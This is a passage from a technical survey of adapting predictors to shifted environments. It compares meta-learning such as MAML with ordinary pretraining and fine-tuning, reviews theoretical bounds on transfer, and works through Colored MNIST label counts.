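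On Colored MNIST, switching reaches only 73% accuracy, while the reversed colour rule would reach 90%. To improve on this, some methods that combine invariance and adaptation use the invariant predictor to assign provisional labels to the target examples, then use those labels to relearn how colour relates to the class.

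## Meta-learning compared with ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning

Many studies of meta-learning compare a model that adapts with one that does not. A stronger baseline is a network trained on the pooled data in the ordinary way (pretraining) and then adapted to the same few labelled target samples (fine-tuning). If this baseline works as well as meta-learning, there is no need for episodes, inner loops or second derivatives.

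### Good features and a new last layer

This objection came from work on few-shot image benchmarks, notably by Wei-Yu Chen and colleagues (2019) and Yonglong Tian and colleagues (2020). *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites both among the studies in which pretrained networks beat many meta-learning algorithms. Tian and colleagues train one network to tell apart all the training classes at once, then freeze its features and fit a new last layer to the labelled examples of each new task.

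The earlier experiments on feature reuse make this plausible, because ordinary training on the same photographs may produce features as good as MAML's. A learned starting point also helps little if only the last layer changes, because fitting a linear layer to fixed features, with a small penalty on large weights, is a convex problem with a single solution. Gradient descent reaches that solution from any starting point if it runs for long enough.

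Retraining the last layer can also correct the weight on an unstable feature, such as the portable scanner's mark. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is enough for robustness to spurious correlations. Retraining can't work if ERM has discarded the invariant feature altogether.

### How fine-tuning can damage features

Fine-tuning every layer lets the network change in more ways, some of which can do harm when there are few labels. For example, suppose a pretrained network computes a single feature, $x_1 + x_2$, and the label in the target environment equals this feature exactly. The network gets a new last layer, a single weight that starts at 0. By chance, all the labelled target samples have $x_2 = 0$.

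Retraining only the last layer moves its weight to 1, which makes the model correct for every input. Fine-tuning both layers in small steps raises the last weight to 0.79 and the feature's dependence on $x_1$ to 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model fits every sample and training stops. But the feature's dependence on $x_2$ is still 1, because $x_2$ is zero in every sample. The model therefore predicts $x_1 + 0.79\,x_2$, which is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero.

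Freezing the features limits adaptation, because the last layer cannot supply information that the features lack. In *Meta-learning For Few-Shot Time Series Crop Type Classification*, Reuss, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) compared training only the last layer with fine-tuning all layers, using satellite data with 20 labelled fields per crop. Fine-tuning all layers was better for every training method they tried. It raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.3% after ordinary pretraining, and from 38.6% to 49.3% after MAML. Many of the crops in the target environment were absent from training, so the existing features probably did not distinguish them well.

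### Project and Probe

Even a last layer can have too many weights for a handful of labels. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, use a pretrained image model that turns each picture into 1,024 numbers, so a classifier fitted to 16 labelled pictures has 64 times as many weights as labels. Their method first uses the source data to select a few useful combinations of those numbers:

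1. Run every source and target image through the frozen network to get its feature vector $f(x)$, of length $D$.
2. On the source data, find the direction $\Pi_1$ that best predicts the label.
3. Find the best direction at right angles to all earlier ones, and repeat until there are $d$ of them:

$$\Pi_i = \arg\min_{\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\ell(\Pi \cdot f(x),\, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi \perp \Pi_1, \dots, \Pi_{i-1}.$$

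4. Describe each target image by its $d$ projections, and fit a linear classifier to the $M$ labelled ones.

Steps 2 and 3 are the projection, and step 4 is the probe. Each new direction must be at right angles to the earlier ones, which forces it to add something new. When Chen and colleagues dropped this requirement, the method often learned only the unstable feature and failed on large shifts.

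In Colored MNIST, the number of directions a probe needs depends on the target. With shape and colour each coded as $+1$ or $-1$ and squared error as the loss, the first direction in the pooled training data is 0.44 times shape plus 0.90 times colour, so its sign always follows colour. The second is 0.90 times shape minus 0.44 times colour, and its sign follows shape. In the usual target, where colour reverses, the first direction alone gives 90% accuracy once the probe has learned from the labels to flip its sign. In a target where colour is useless, the first direction gives 50% and the second 75%, so the probe needs both.

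The general trade-off appears in a bound on the excess risk of the probe $\hat w_d$. Apart from constant factors, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T(\hat w_d) - \min_w R_T(w) \;\lesssim\; \big\|(I - \mathbf{\Pi}_d)\,w_T^*\big\| + \frac{\sqrt{d} + B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

Here $R_T$ is the risk in the target, $w_T^*$ is the best linear classifier there on all $D$ features, $\mathbf{\Pi}_d$ projects onto the chosen directions, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The first term is the bias, the part of the best classifier that lies outside the chosen directions. The second term is the variance, the error from fitting $d$ weights to $M$ labels. Going from 1,024 directions to 4 divides $\sqrt{d}$ by 16, and the same reduction from more labels would take 256 times as many. A larger shift increases the bias but not the variance, so it calls for more directions. In a simulation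 with 20 features, one direction was best at every sample size without a shift, while the largest shift required all 20.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on six image datasets and reported a 5–15% improvement over earlier methods such as last-layer retraining. The gains were smaller on the two largest datasets. One contains 17 kinds of animal, with different subgroups, such as different breeds, in the target data. The other contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, and its target images are from Africa.

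| Dataset and labels per class | Last-layer retraining | Project and Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, 1 | 87.1% | 91.2% |
| Animals, 2 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Animals, 5 | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Satellite images, 1 | 17.5% | 20.2% |
| Satellite images, 2 | 24.0% | 28.7% |
| Satellite images, 5 | 35.1% | 37.2% |

A user would need more labels than these numbers suggest, because Chen and colleagues also used separate labelled target data to choose the settings, including $d$. One of the allowed values of $d$ was 1,024, which makes the method nearly the same as last-layer retraining, so with a well-chosen $d$ it could hardly do worse than last-layer retraining. The experiments include no meta-learning method, but they show that plain last-layer retraining is not the best way to adapt an ordinarily pretrained model, so meta-learning has a stronger baseline to beat.

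### A controlled test on earthquake signals

The most systematic comparison under a known shift is *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (Myren, Parikh and Klein, 2026), which introduces a seismology benchmark called SeisTask. The model must decide whether a five-second recording contains an earthquake signal or only noise. The signals come from a simulator with five settings: the number of underground layers, the number of round inclusions in them, the wave speed, and the frequency and shape of the source. Each setting has three levels, giving $3^5 = 243$ tasks, each of which serves as an environment. Each task has 210 recordings of a simulated signal mixed with real noise five times as powerful, and 210 recordings of noise alone.

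Myren and colleagues wanted the held-out tasks to be really different from the training tasks, so they trained a separate network on each task and measured how similarly each pair of networks represented the same recordings. Networks with more similar representations did better on each other's tasks, which suggests the measure was informative. They then grouped the tasks by similarity, used one cluster of 102 as target environments, and kept the other 141 for training and validation. Another 35 target tasks used recordings of real earthquakes, sorted by how clearly the signal stood out from the noise.

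The experiment compared four approaches. Reptile and FOMAML trained on the tasks separately, while ordinary training pooled them, and all three then fine-tuned on the target task. The fourth approach trained a new network from scratch on each target task. The networks had 389, 3,921, 24,593 or 274,017 parameters. Training used between 10 and 100 recordings per class from each task. Fine-tuning ran for up to 20 rounds and used 1, 5, 10 or 50 recordings per class from the target task. With 20 repetitions of each combination, the first three approaches required 2,400 trained models.

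On the real earthquakes, meta-learning matched or beat pooled training in almost every combination, most clearly when data was scarce. On the 102 simulated targets, it usually did at least as well, but it no longer did better when both the network and the training set were large. The accuracies of all three methods became similar with more target labels and larger networks. This fits the earlier two-environment example, where MAML's starting point mattered after one step but would hardly have mattered after ten.

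Meta-learning also adapted more quickly and overfitted less. Over the first five rounds of fine-tuning, it was usually at least as accurate as pooled training. In one case with 24,593 parameters and one label per class, pooled training eventually reached a higher accuracy on the simulated targets, then lost some of that gain as fine-tuning continued. A user with one label per class has no spare labels for deciding when to stop. The overall comparison uses each method's best accuracy from any round, so it probably understates the practical advantage of meta-learning.

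Training from scratch looked surprisingly strong on the real earthquakes. Both kinds of pretrained network beat it only when they had at most 20 recordings per class from each training task and at least five per class from the target. Myren and colleagues infer that more training makes a network harder to move to an unfamiliar distribution. A simpler explanation is that training from scratch also received more target data as the other methods received more training data. By their description, its target data increased from 15 to 150 recordings per class, whereas fine-tuning never used more than 50.

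Myren and colleagues also tested whether training on a more varied mix of tasks helps. Instead of drawing every task equally often, they gave each branch of the similarity tree equal weight, so that near-duplicates appeared less often. This lowered accuracy on the simulated targets, where the reweighting favoured training tasks less like the targets, and raised it on the real earthquakes, where it favoured tasks more like them. Similarity to the target therefore seems to matter more than variety, although the evidence is one comparison in each direction. The similarity measure also has limits. By that measure, the real earthquakes were moderately similar to the simulated tasks, yet networks adapted to them more slowly than to the simulated targets.

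The experiments used only networks that are tiny by current standards, and they never varied the number of training tasks. The results are most relevant to specialised sensors, where small networks and scarce labels are normal.

### Diversity of the training data

Miranda and colleagues had proposed that diversity determines whether MAML or pretraining performs better. They noted that Tian's comparison used different network architectures for different methods, so they used the same architecture and optimiser for both and trained every model to convergence.

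Their measure of diversity starts by running a task's examples through a fixed pretrained network and refitting its last layer. A vector then records how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. The diversity of a dataset is the average cosine distance between the vectors of two random tasks. To compare accuracies, they use the effect size

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{pretraining}} - \mu_{\text{MAML}}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}},$$

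where each $\mu$ is an average accuracy over 300 to 500 tasks, and they count a difference of less than one percentage point as a tie.

| Image datasets | Pretraining wins | MAML wins | Ties | Average effect, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 with low diversity | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.09 in favour of pretraining |
| 9 with high diversity | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0.11 in favour of MAML |

Both averages are small, at less than two percentage points each, since one point corresponds to an effect of about 0.06 in most of these experiments. Including the ties brings the high-diversity average below 0.04. The comparisons are also not independent, because 16 of the 42 in the high-diversity group use a single dataset with networks of different widths. There was no difference between the two methods in a further test with the language model GPT-2.

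The effects on individual datasets within the low-diversity group are much larger, and they go against the proposed explanation. MAML did better on the three least diverse datasets, and pretraining did better on five of the six most diverse. The effects range from 1.33 in favour of pretraining, on texture photographs, to 1.04 in favour of MAML, on bird species. Something other than diversity, as measured here, must explain differences this large.

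In *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning*, Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda (2025) measured how closely accuracy follows dataset diversity across twelve image datasets. Diversity accounted for 15% of the variation in accuracy after pretraining and about 40% after full MAML, but only 15–17% after first-order MAML. These figures don't show which method is more accurate. The datasets differ in difficulty (Omniglot is both diverse and easy), and the study did not control for the amount of training data. If each dataset counts as one observation, the weaker correlations could easily be due to chance.

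### Crop classification across countries

The study by Reuss and colleagues is closer to practical use. Their dataset, EuroCropsML, pairs a year of satellite measurements of each field with the crop the farmer declared. The models were first trained on Latvian fields, with 103 crop types, and then adapted to Estonian fields, with 127. For meta-learning, each episode used a few crops from one Latvian region. All the methods used the same small transformer. The table gives accuracy in Estonia by the number of labelled fields per crop, and the initial training time.

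| Method | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 500 | Initial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 17% | 33% | 49% | 52% | 63% | None |
| Ordinary pretraining | 14% | 20% | 37% | 46% | 58% | 0.7 hours |
| FOMAML | 21% | 23% | 48% | 52% | 62% | 4.1 hours |
| ANIL | 19% | 25% | 49% | 56% | 65% | 3.8 hours |
| MAML | 18% | 26% | 51% | 55% | 65% | 5.3 hours |

MAML beats ordinary pretraining at every sample size, by 14 points with 20 labels per crop, but most of its lead comes from recognising meadows. In Estonia, 48% of fields are meadow, so a model that always predicted meadow would score about as well as most of these models do with 20 labels. Reuss and colleagues therefore also report accuracy without meadow. With 20 labels, accuracy on the other crops grown in both countries was 33% with ordinary pretraining, 34% with MAML and 36% with ANIL, compared with 17% for a network trained from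 scratch. On crops missing from the Latvian training data, ordinary pretraining did best, at 15% against 6% for MAML, though its results varied widely between runs.

With 20 labels per crop, adding Portugal to the training data lowered accuracy from 37% to 29% for ordinary pretraining and from 51% to 45% for MAML, while a network with no pretraining stayed at 49%. Reuss and colleagues take MAML's slightly larger lead over ordinary pretraining as a sign that diversity favours MAML, but the lead grew only because MAML lost less accuracy. Portugal's climate, soils and growing seasons differ from those of the Baltic countries, so this result is consistent with SeisTask's finding that extra environments help only if they resemble the target.

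Meta-learning adds time mainly in the initial training, which took five to seven times as long as ordinary pretraining on Latvian data. Adapting to 500 labels per crop took four to eight minutes on average for every method in the table. MAML also has separate learning rates for its inner and outer loops, which interact and need tuning. Reuss and colleagues used 1,000 further labelled Estonian fields to choose settings and decide when to stop, more than a user with one label per crop would have. They advise trying ordinary pretraining first.

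### Where each approach does better

The case for meta-learning over ordinary fine-tuning is strongest when the network is small, each training environment provides little data, and the target has only a few labels. Many scientific sensors fit this description, and there may be no large pretrained model for their data. For photographs, large pretrained models already supply good features, so retraining only the last layer saves computation, preferably using a few feature directions chosen from source data. Fine-tuning all the layers makes sense when the features are inadequate and there are enough labels to improve them. If the training environments are very different from the target and there are dozens of labels per class, training from scratch may beat both meta-learning and fine-tuning.

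Meta-learning can also have an advantage that does not depend on the size of the network. In the earlier variant of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in half the environments and 10% in the rest. In the pooled data, colour agrees with the label exactly half the time, so encoding it does not help ERM, and Project and Probe would have no basis for selecting it. Retraining the last layer on features without colour cannot exceed 75% accuracy. Training on episodes favours keeping colour, because a few labels from each environment show whether colour usually agrees with the label there, and the adapted model can approach 90%. SeisTask does not test this possibility, because a signal in the recording means an earthquake in every task.

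## What the training environments must be like

Training on episodes teaches a model to adapt to environments like those in training, but a new environment may differ in kind, as the target environment in Colored MNIST does. Like an ordinary classifier, a meta-learner has to generalise from training examples to new examples, but it also has to generalise from training environments to new ones. For that purpose, a million scans from one hospital count as only one environment.

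### Environments drawn from one distribution

Most theory of meta-learning treats environments as ordinary learning theory treats examples, as independent random draws from a single distribution. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, gives the classic version. A distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ produces $n$ training environments, and each of these produces $m$ labelled examples. (Baxter calls $\mathcal{Q}$ itself the environment and each draw from it a task.) The learner uses these data to choose a set $H$ of candidate predictors, such as all linear classifiers on one particular set of features. In each new environment, it then only has to pick a predictor from $H$. A good set has a low value of

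$$\mathrm{er}_{\mathcal{Q}}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{Q}}\Big[\min_{h \in H} R^e(h)\Big],$$

which is the error of the best candidate in an environment, averaged over all environments that $\mathcal{Q}$ might produce.

Baxter proves that if $n$ and $m$ are large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, this value is at most $\varepsilon$ above the average training error for every set the learner might choose. The number of examples needed per environment scales as $a + b/n$, where $a$ is the number needed if the right features are already known and $b$ measures the complexity of the possible features. For example, if $a$ is 50 and $b$ is 10,000, ten environments need about 1,050 examples each and a thousand need about 60 each.

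The guarantee covers only the average error across environments, so the set may contain no good predictor for some of them. If the average training error is 2% and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, up to a tenth of new hospitals could have a best achievable error of 30% or more. The constants are also so large that, for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem requires about 130,000 environments even for the simplest choice of features. The theorem is therefore useful for estimating how the requirements scale, but not for deciding how many hospitals to recruit.

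The assumption of random draws matters more in practice. Ten teaching hospitals that agreed to share their data are not a random sample of all hospitals. If a rural clinic had no chance of being among them, the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

### Features that environments share

Maurer and colleagues showed in 2016 that if the training environments are assumed only to be random draws, the error from learning shared features may fall only with the number of environments, however much data each provides. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, obtain a better result by assuming instead that the training environments cover what the target needs.

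In their simplest model, the inputs have $d$ dimensions, but only $k$ combinations of them matter. These combinations are the same in every environment, while the weights on them differ. The learner estimates the combinations from $T$ training environments with $n_1$ examples each, then fits $k$ weights to $n_2$ labelled target samples. Apart from constants and logarithms, its excess risk is at most

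$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk}{c\,n_1 T} + \frac{k}{n_2}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $c$ measures how well the training inputs cover the target's. Learning from the target samples alone gives $\sigma^2 d/n_2$.

Suppose there are 1,000 input dimensions, 5 useful combinations, 20 training environments with 5,000 examples each, and 50 labelled target samples, with $c = 1$. The first term is $5{,}000/100{,}000 = 0.05$ and the second is $5/50 = 0.10$, so the bound is 0.15 times the noise variance. Without the training environments it would be 20 times the noise variance, and reducing it to 0.15 would take about 6,700 target labels. Doubling the training data reduces the total to 0.125, but with only 50 target labels, more training data can't bring it below 0.10. Doubling the target labels instead reduces it to 0.10.

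This result requires the training inputs to vary in every direction in which the target's inputs vary. If they vary only a tenth as much as the target's in some direction, $c$ is 0.1 and the first term is ten times larger. The weights in the training environments must also point in all $k$ directions about equally. Finally, each training environment must have many more examples than input dimensions, so the theorem doesn't cover collections of many tiny environments.

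Colored MNIST is an example of uneven coverage. With label, shape and colour each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the best linear rule gives shape a weight of 0.21 and colour 0.71 in the environment with 90% agreement, and 0.35 and 0.49 in the one with 80%. These two rules span the space of shape and colour weights, but 97% of their combined squared weight lies along one direction, close to the first one that Project and Probe selects. In the target, the best weights are 0.21 and $-0.71$, so 43% of the squared weight lies in the perpendicular direction, which training barely covers. Reversing the sign of the main direction is enough to classify accurately, but good probability estimates require the perpendicular direction too.

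Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the analysis to neural networks and other loss functions. Their bound on excess risk has the form

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{H}) + T\,C(\mathcal{F})}{n_1 T}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal{F})}{n_2}},$$

where $C(\mathcal{H})$ is the complexity of the shared features and $C(\mathcal{F})$ that of the part fitted to each environment. The number $\nu$ measures the diversity of the training environments. It is small if features that work well in training can still be badly wrong for some new environment. At $\nu = 0.01$, the first term is 100 times larger than at $\nu = 1$, and because of the square root it takes 10,000 times as much training data to compensate. If no training environment uses some part of the features, the data cannot distinguish the right version of that part from a wrong one, and transfer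 to a target that needs it is impossible.

This more general bound assumes that all environments have the same distribution of inputs. It therefore applies to hospitals that interpret the same scans differently, but not to hospitals whose scanners produce different images.

Both analyses also assume that every environment's rule depends only on the shared features. Datta, Hengartner and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization*, let each environment's weights deviate from the shared directions at random. With $p$ inputs and $k$ shared directions, the shared part accounts for a fraction

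$$\frac{k}{k + \varphi\,(p-k)}$$

of the variance in the weights, where $\varphi$ is the variance in each remaining direction relative to a shared one. With 100 inputs and 5 shared directions, the fraction is 84% if $\varphi = 0.01$ but only 34% if $\varphi = 0.1$. Small deviations add up over 95 directions. Datta and colleagues find that a learner's ability to recover the shared directions, and therefore to predict well in a new environment, depends on this fraction as well as on the numbers of environments and examples.

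They measure task diversity by $\varphi$, so "diversity" is harmful in their model and helpful in Tripuraneni and colleagues' model. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of variation. Environments should vary widely in how they use the shared features, but share as much of the relevant structure as possible. A single diversity score for a dataset mixes the two kinds, which may be one reason such scores have been poor predictors of when MAML beats pretraining.

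### More environments of the wrong kind

What happens if the target environments come from a different distribution? Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, first answers this for ordinary prediction. With $n$ training environments and $m$ examples from each, the expected gap between training loss and target loss is at most

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2 D} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(\theta; Z)}{nm}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 \sum_i I(W_i; Z_i \mid \theta)}{nm}}.$$

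In this formula, $\sigma$ limits how widely the loss can vary, $Z_i$ is the data from environment $i$, and $Z$ is all the training data. The first term contains $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution from the target distribution, and it stays the same however many environments or examples the learner collects. The second term depends on how much information the shared parameters $\theta$ contain about $Z$, and the third on how much the adapted parameters $W_i$ contain about $Z_i$. The second and third terms can shrink with more data.

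For error rates, $\sigma$ is at most 1/2, so the first term is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Suppose colour agrees with the label for 80% of images in every training environment. If it agrees for 75% in the target environment, the mismatch adds 6 percentage points to the bound. If it agrees for 10%, the mismatch adds 83 points, which makes the bound nearly useless. Some learners may do better than the bound suggests, because it covers all learning algorithms with the same information terms, including ones that, unlike a prototypical network, cannot relearn the direction of the colour rule.

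Liu also considers training on a broad range of environments when the target is one of the kinds included. In this case, the bound sums a quantity over all the training environments but divides by only the number of the target's kind. Adding weakly related environments therefore helps little and can make the bound worse, while adding related ones in proportion lets the learner improve its shared parameters. The experiments are consistent with this, although a worse bound does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. On SeisTask, similarity to the target seemed to matter more than variety, and adding Portuguese fields to the Latvian ones made crop models less accurate in Estonia.

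### How many environments are enough

IRM needs more training environments than there are unstable features, at least in the linear model where researchers could count them. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) study a broader problem for predictors that do not adapt. They want to use data from $k$ well-resourced hospitals to build a diagnostic model for a rural population, without assuming anything about how that population resembles the hospitals' patients.

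The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the class has an error of at most $\alpha$ at every hospital. For some $\beta$ above $\alpha$, every classifier with an error of at most $\beta$ at every hospital counts as consistent with the evidence. The learner must do nearly as well in the target as the worst of these classifiers. Even the worst one does well there if the hospitals are informative, but if the hospitals are all alike, some may fail badly, which makes the guarantee useless.

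The number of training examples this takes depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Leaving out logarithmic factors and the role of the failure probability, Dwork and colleagues prove that the learner needs about

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,kd$$

examples in total. If the comparison also includes classifiers that fail at up to a fraction $\gamma$ of the hospitals, $k$ in this formula becomes $1/\gamma$. With 200 hospitals and $\gamma = 5\%$, the requirement falls tenfold, because the learner can collect data from a random selection of hospitals. But the guarantee is weaker, since the worst classifier in this larger group may do worse in the target.

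With this saving, a learner needs fewer examples but must still be able to draw on as many hospitals. Dwork, Hu and Shao showed in 2025 that when hospitals are random draws from one distribution, the number needed grows with the class's "domain shattering dimension". This analogue of VC dimension for whole environments reflects how freely classifiers in the class can succeed in some environments while failing in others, so a learner needs few hospitals when each classifier tends to succeed in all of them or fail in all of them.

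In the worst case, labelled target samples do not reduce the amount of training data required until there are about $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed extra error. With that many, the learner could ignore the hospitals and train on the target alone. Du and colleagues show that 50 target labels can be as useful as thousands, but they assume that the target shares its features with the training environments. Without some such assumption, the learner cannot determine from a few labels which of the patterns it learned from other hospitals still apply.

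### In-context learning outside the training range

Trained networks can do better than these theorems guarantee. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this by training transformers on part of a space of environments and testing them on the rest. In each environment the label is $y = w \cdot x$, where $x$ is a random ten-dimensional input and $w$ is a vector of length 1 that defines the environment's rule. Two rules are the same when the angle between their vectors is 0°, are uncorrelated at 90°, and make opposite predictions at 180°.

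Goddard and colleagues trained 12 models on contexts of up to 50 examples. The training rules came from within an angle $\varphi$ of a fixed direction, and $\varphi$ varied by model from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. The researchers then tested each model on rules at every angle from that direction, up to nearly 180°.

Models trained on a range narrower than about 120° did well on new rules within that range and worse on rules outside it. When the range was wider than about 120°, the error was low and similar for all rules, including those nearly opposite the centre of the range. The transition came at about 135° with noisy labels and in a classification version of the problem. Changing the number of dimensions or using two or three layers instead of ten did not noticeably move the transition.

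A training range of 120° from the centre spans two thirds of the possible angles, but in ten dimensions it contains 94% of all rules. The models therefore generalised to the remaining 6%, although these were the rules least like the ones in training. In three dimensions the same range contains only 75% of rules, so the share of rules covered doesn't explain where the transition occurs. Models trained within only 45° of the centre, which covers less than 1% of rules in ten dimensions, already generalised to some extent, doing better on distant rules than a learner that always chose the nearest rule in its training range.

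The ideal Bayesian learner in that comparison gives no probability to rules outside the training range. The transformers beat it on distant rules because they had not fully learned the limits of that range. The ideal learner that never reverses colour in Colored MNIST may therefore be too pessimistic a model of a real network. Colored MNIST is still a hard case by this measure, because the best linear rules in its two training environments are only 19° apart, while the target's rule is 128° from one and 147° from the other.

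The number of training rules matters as well as their range. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 distinct rules. With too few rules, models memorised them and failed on new rules, even those within the training range. Models generalised beyond that range only when they were trained on many rules from a wide range.

Broad training also has a disadvantage when labels are scarce. With short contexts, narrowly trained models were more accurate within their training range than ordinary least squares, because their training had already narrowed down the likely rules. Broadly trained models performed much like least squares, which needs ten examples to determine ten weights. A developer who expects only a few labels per hospital, and only familiar kinds of hospital, may therefore do better with narrower training.

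Training on a wide range of rules doesn't protect against every change. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed when the input distribution changed, and others in which they failed on rules orthogonal to all those in training. They suspect the first failure came from too little variety in the training inputs.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that in-context learning is robust to a more limited kind of shift. They study regression problems of varying difficulty, where smoother functions are easier to learn. If $\pi$ is the distribution of environments in training and $\mu$ the distribution in testing, the transformer's excess risk under $\mu$ is at most

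$$4B\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\big)\,\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{Bayes}}(\mu).$$

$B$ limits the size of the average label, and $\mathcal{E}$ is how much worse the transformer is than the ideal Bayesian learner on the training distribution. The last term is that ideal learner's own excess risk in the test environments. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(\mu,\pi)$ measures the shift between distributions and multiplies $\mathcal{E}$, but a large enough transformer with enough training data can make $\mathcal{E}$ as small as desired. The last term falls with the number of labelled examples at the best possible rate, even compared with a method that knows $\mu$.

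Suppose rural clinics make up 1% of training environments and all test environments. Then $\chi^2 + 1$ is 100, and the first term is ten times larger than it would be without a shift. More training can compensate for that. If training includes no rural clinics, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Ma and colleagues therefore list environments outside the training range, large shifts, small transformers and too little training data as cases where fine-tuning may still help. Their theorem covers changes in how common each kind of environment is. Goddard and colleagues observed success on kinds that were absent from training, but there is not yet a comparable proof for that case.

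### Confounded contexts in tabular models

A model trained on a vast range of environments can still predict badly if the labelled examples in its context come from the wrong environment. *Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou et al., 2026) studies tabular models that receive labelled rows from one or more hospitals and predict outcomes at another. Each row contains a health signal $C$, which affects the outcome, and an equipment artefact $S$, which does not. Patient demographics influence both the outcome and the artefact, so the artefact predicts the outcome within a hospital. But it is an unstable feature because equipment differs between hospitals.

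For ridge regression, which fits a linear rule to the context and penalises large weights, the effect has a simple formula. If $C$ and $S$ are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the weights are

$$w_C = \frac{\rho_C}{1+\lambda}, \qquad w_S = \frac{\rho_S}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\rho_C$ and $\rho_S$ are their covariances with the outcome and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty shrinks both weights equally, so it never makes the model prefer the health signal. More rows don't help either, because they only estimate the same misleading covariance more precisely.

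To measure reliance on the artefact, Vlontzos and colleagues replace $S$ with a value from another hospital and calculate the average change in the prediction. They then do the same for $C$ and divide the first average by the second. A ratio above 1 means the artefact has more influence than $C$. In simulations with $\rho_S = 0.7$ and $\rho_C = 0.3$, the ratio for ridge regression rose from 2.0 with 16 rows to 3.5 with 512. In a separate test with a strong artefact, TabPFN's ratio also rose with more rows, from 3.1 to 5.0. When the artefact was weak, more rows reduced the ratio for both models. TabPFN relied on the artefact more than ridge regression did in only 15 of 64 settings, mostly those where the artefact was strongest.

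They tried two changes to the context. Stratifying takes an equal number of rows from each training hospital. S-swap adds a copy of each row with the artefact taken from another hospital and the outcome unchanged, as evidence that the artefact doesn't matter. The table gives the ratio and the root-mean-square error at new hospitals when the artefact is strong.

| Context | Ridge regression, ratio | Ridge regression, error | TabPFN, ratio | TabPFN, error |
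|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.56 | 5.15 | 5.78 | 3.49 |
| Stratified | 1.27 | 3.45 | 2.17 | 3.18 |
| S-swap | 0.93 | 3.39 | 0.07 | 3.54 |

S-swap almost eliminated TabPFN's reliance on the artefact, cutting the ratio by 98.8%, but slightly raised its error. Stratifying reduced the ratio less but lowered the error by 9%. A low ratio is therefore not enough to show that a model predicts well at a new hospital. For ridge regression, both changes cut the error by about a third.

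The baseline for stratifying is less clear. Vlontzos and colleagues describe the standard context as a uniform sample from all training hospitals, but their simulated hospitals are equally large, so such a sample would already be nearly balanced. The standard ratios also match, to three decimal places, those from their experiments with rows from a single hospital. If the standard context came from one hospital, the improvement comes from using several, which more plausibly explains its size.

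A test on 16,382 human pancreas cells, measured with five sequencing technologies, had similar results. The differences between technologies were real, but Vlontzos and colleagues introduced the misleading relation to the outcome themselves and had to estimate which part of the data was the artefact. S-swap reduced the ratio from 3.4 to 0.4 but raised the error from 1.74 to 9.12, because the altered rows no longer resembled data from any real technology. Stratifying barely changed the ratio and lowered the error slightly, to 1.64.

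None of these contexts contained labelled rows from the new hospital, so the model had no direct evidence of how the artefact relates to the outcome there.

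## How many target labels it takes to improve on an invariant predictor

A few labelled rows from the new hospital would supply that evidence, but the number needed depends on what they have to show. On Colored MNIST, five target labels are usually enough to show that the correlation between colour and label has reversed, but it takes about 50 to show that the reversed colour rule is also more accurate than shape.

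### Label counts on Colored MNIST

As in the earlier variant with two types of environment, the majority of five labelled images shows 99% of the time whether colour agrees with the label on 90% of images or on 10%. In the target, where the rate is 10%, the majority is wrong only if colour agrees with the label on at least three of the five, which has probability

$$10\,(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5\,(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.009.$$

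Comparing reversed colour with shape is harder, because both rules are usually right, and only images on which exactly one of them is right tell them apart. Arjovsky and colleagues flip labels and colours in separate random draws, so the two rules err independently, assuming that the model reads every digit correctly. Colour alone is right on $0.9 \times 0.25 = 22.5\%$ of images, and shape alone on $0.1 \times 0.75 = 7.5\%$. Score an image $+1$ in the first case, $-1$ in the second and 0 otherwise. The score has a mean of 0.15, which is colour's lead in accuracy, and a variance of $0.30 - 0.15^2 = 0.2775$. The average score over $n$ labels has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2775/n}$, so the lead equals two standard errors when

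$$n = \frac{4 \times 0.2775}{0.15^2} \approx 49.$$

The same calculation for other targets shows how quickly the second requirement grows as the lead shrinks.

| Colour's agreement with the label | Lead of reversed colour over shape | Labels to find the direction (99% probability) | Labels for a lead of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 points | 3 | 24 |
| 10% | 15 points | 5 | 49 |
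| 15% | 10 points | 9 | 126 |
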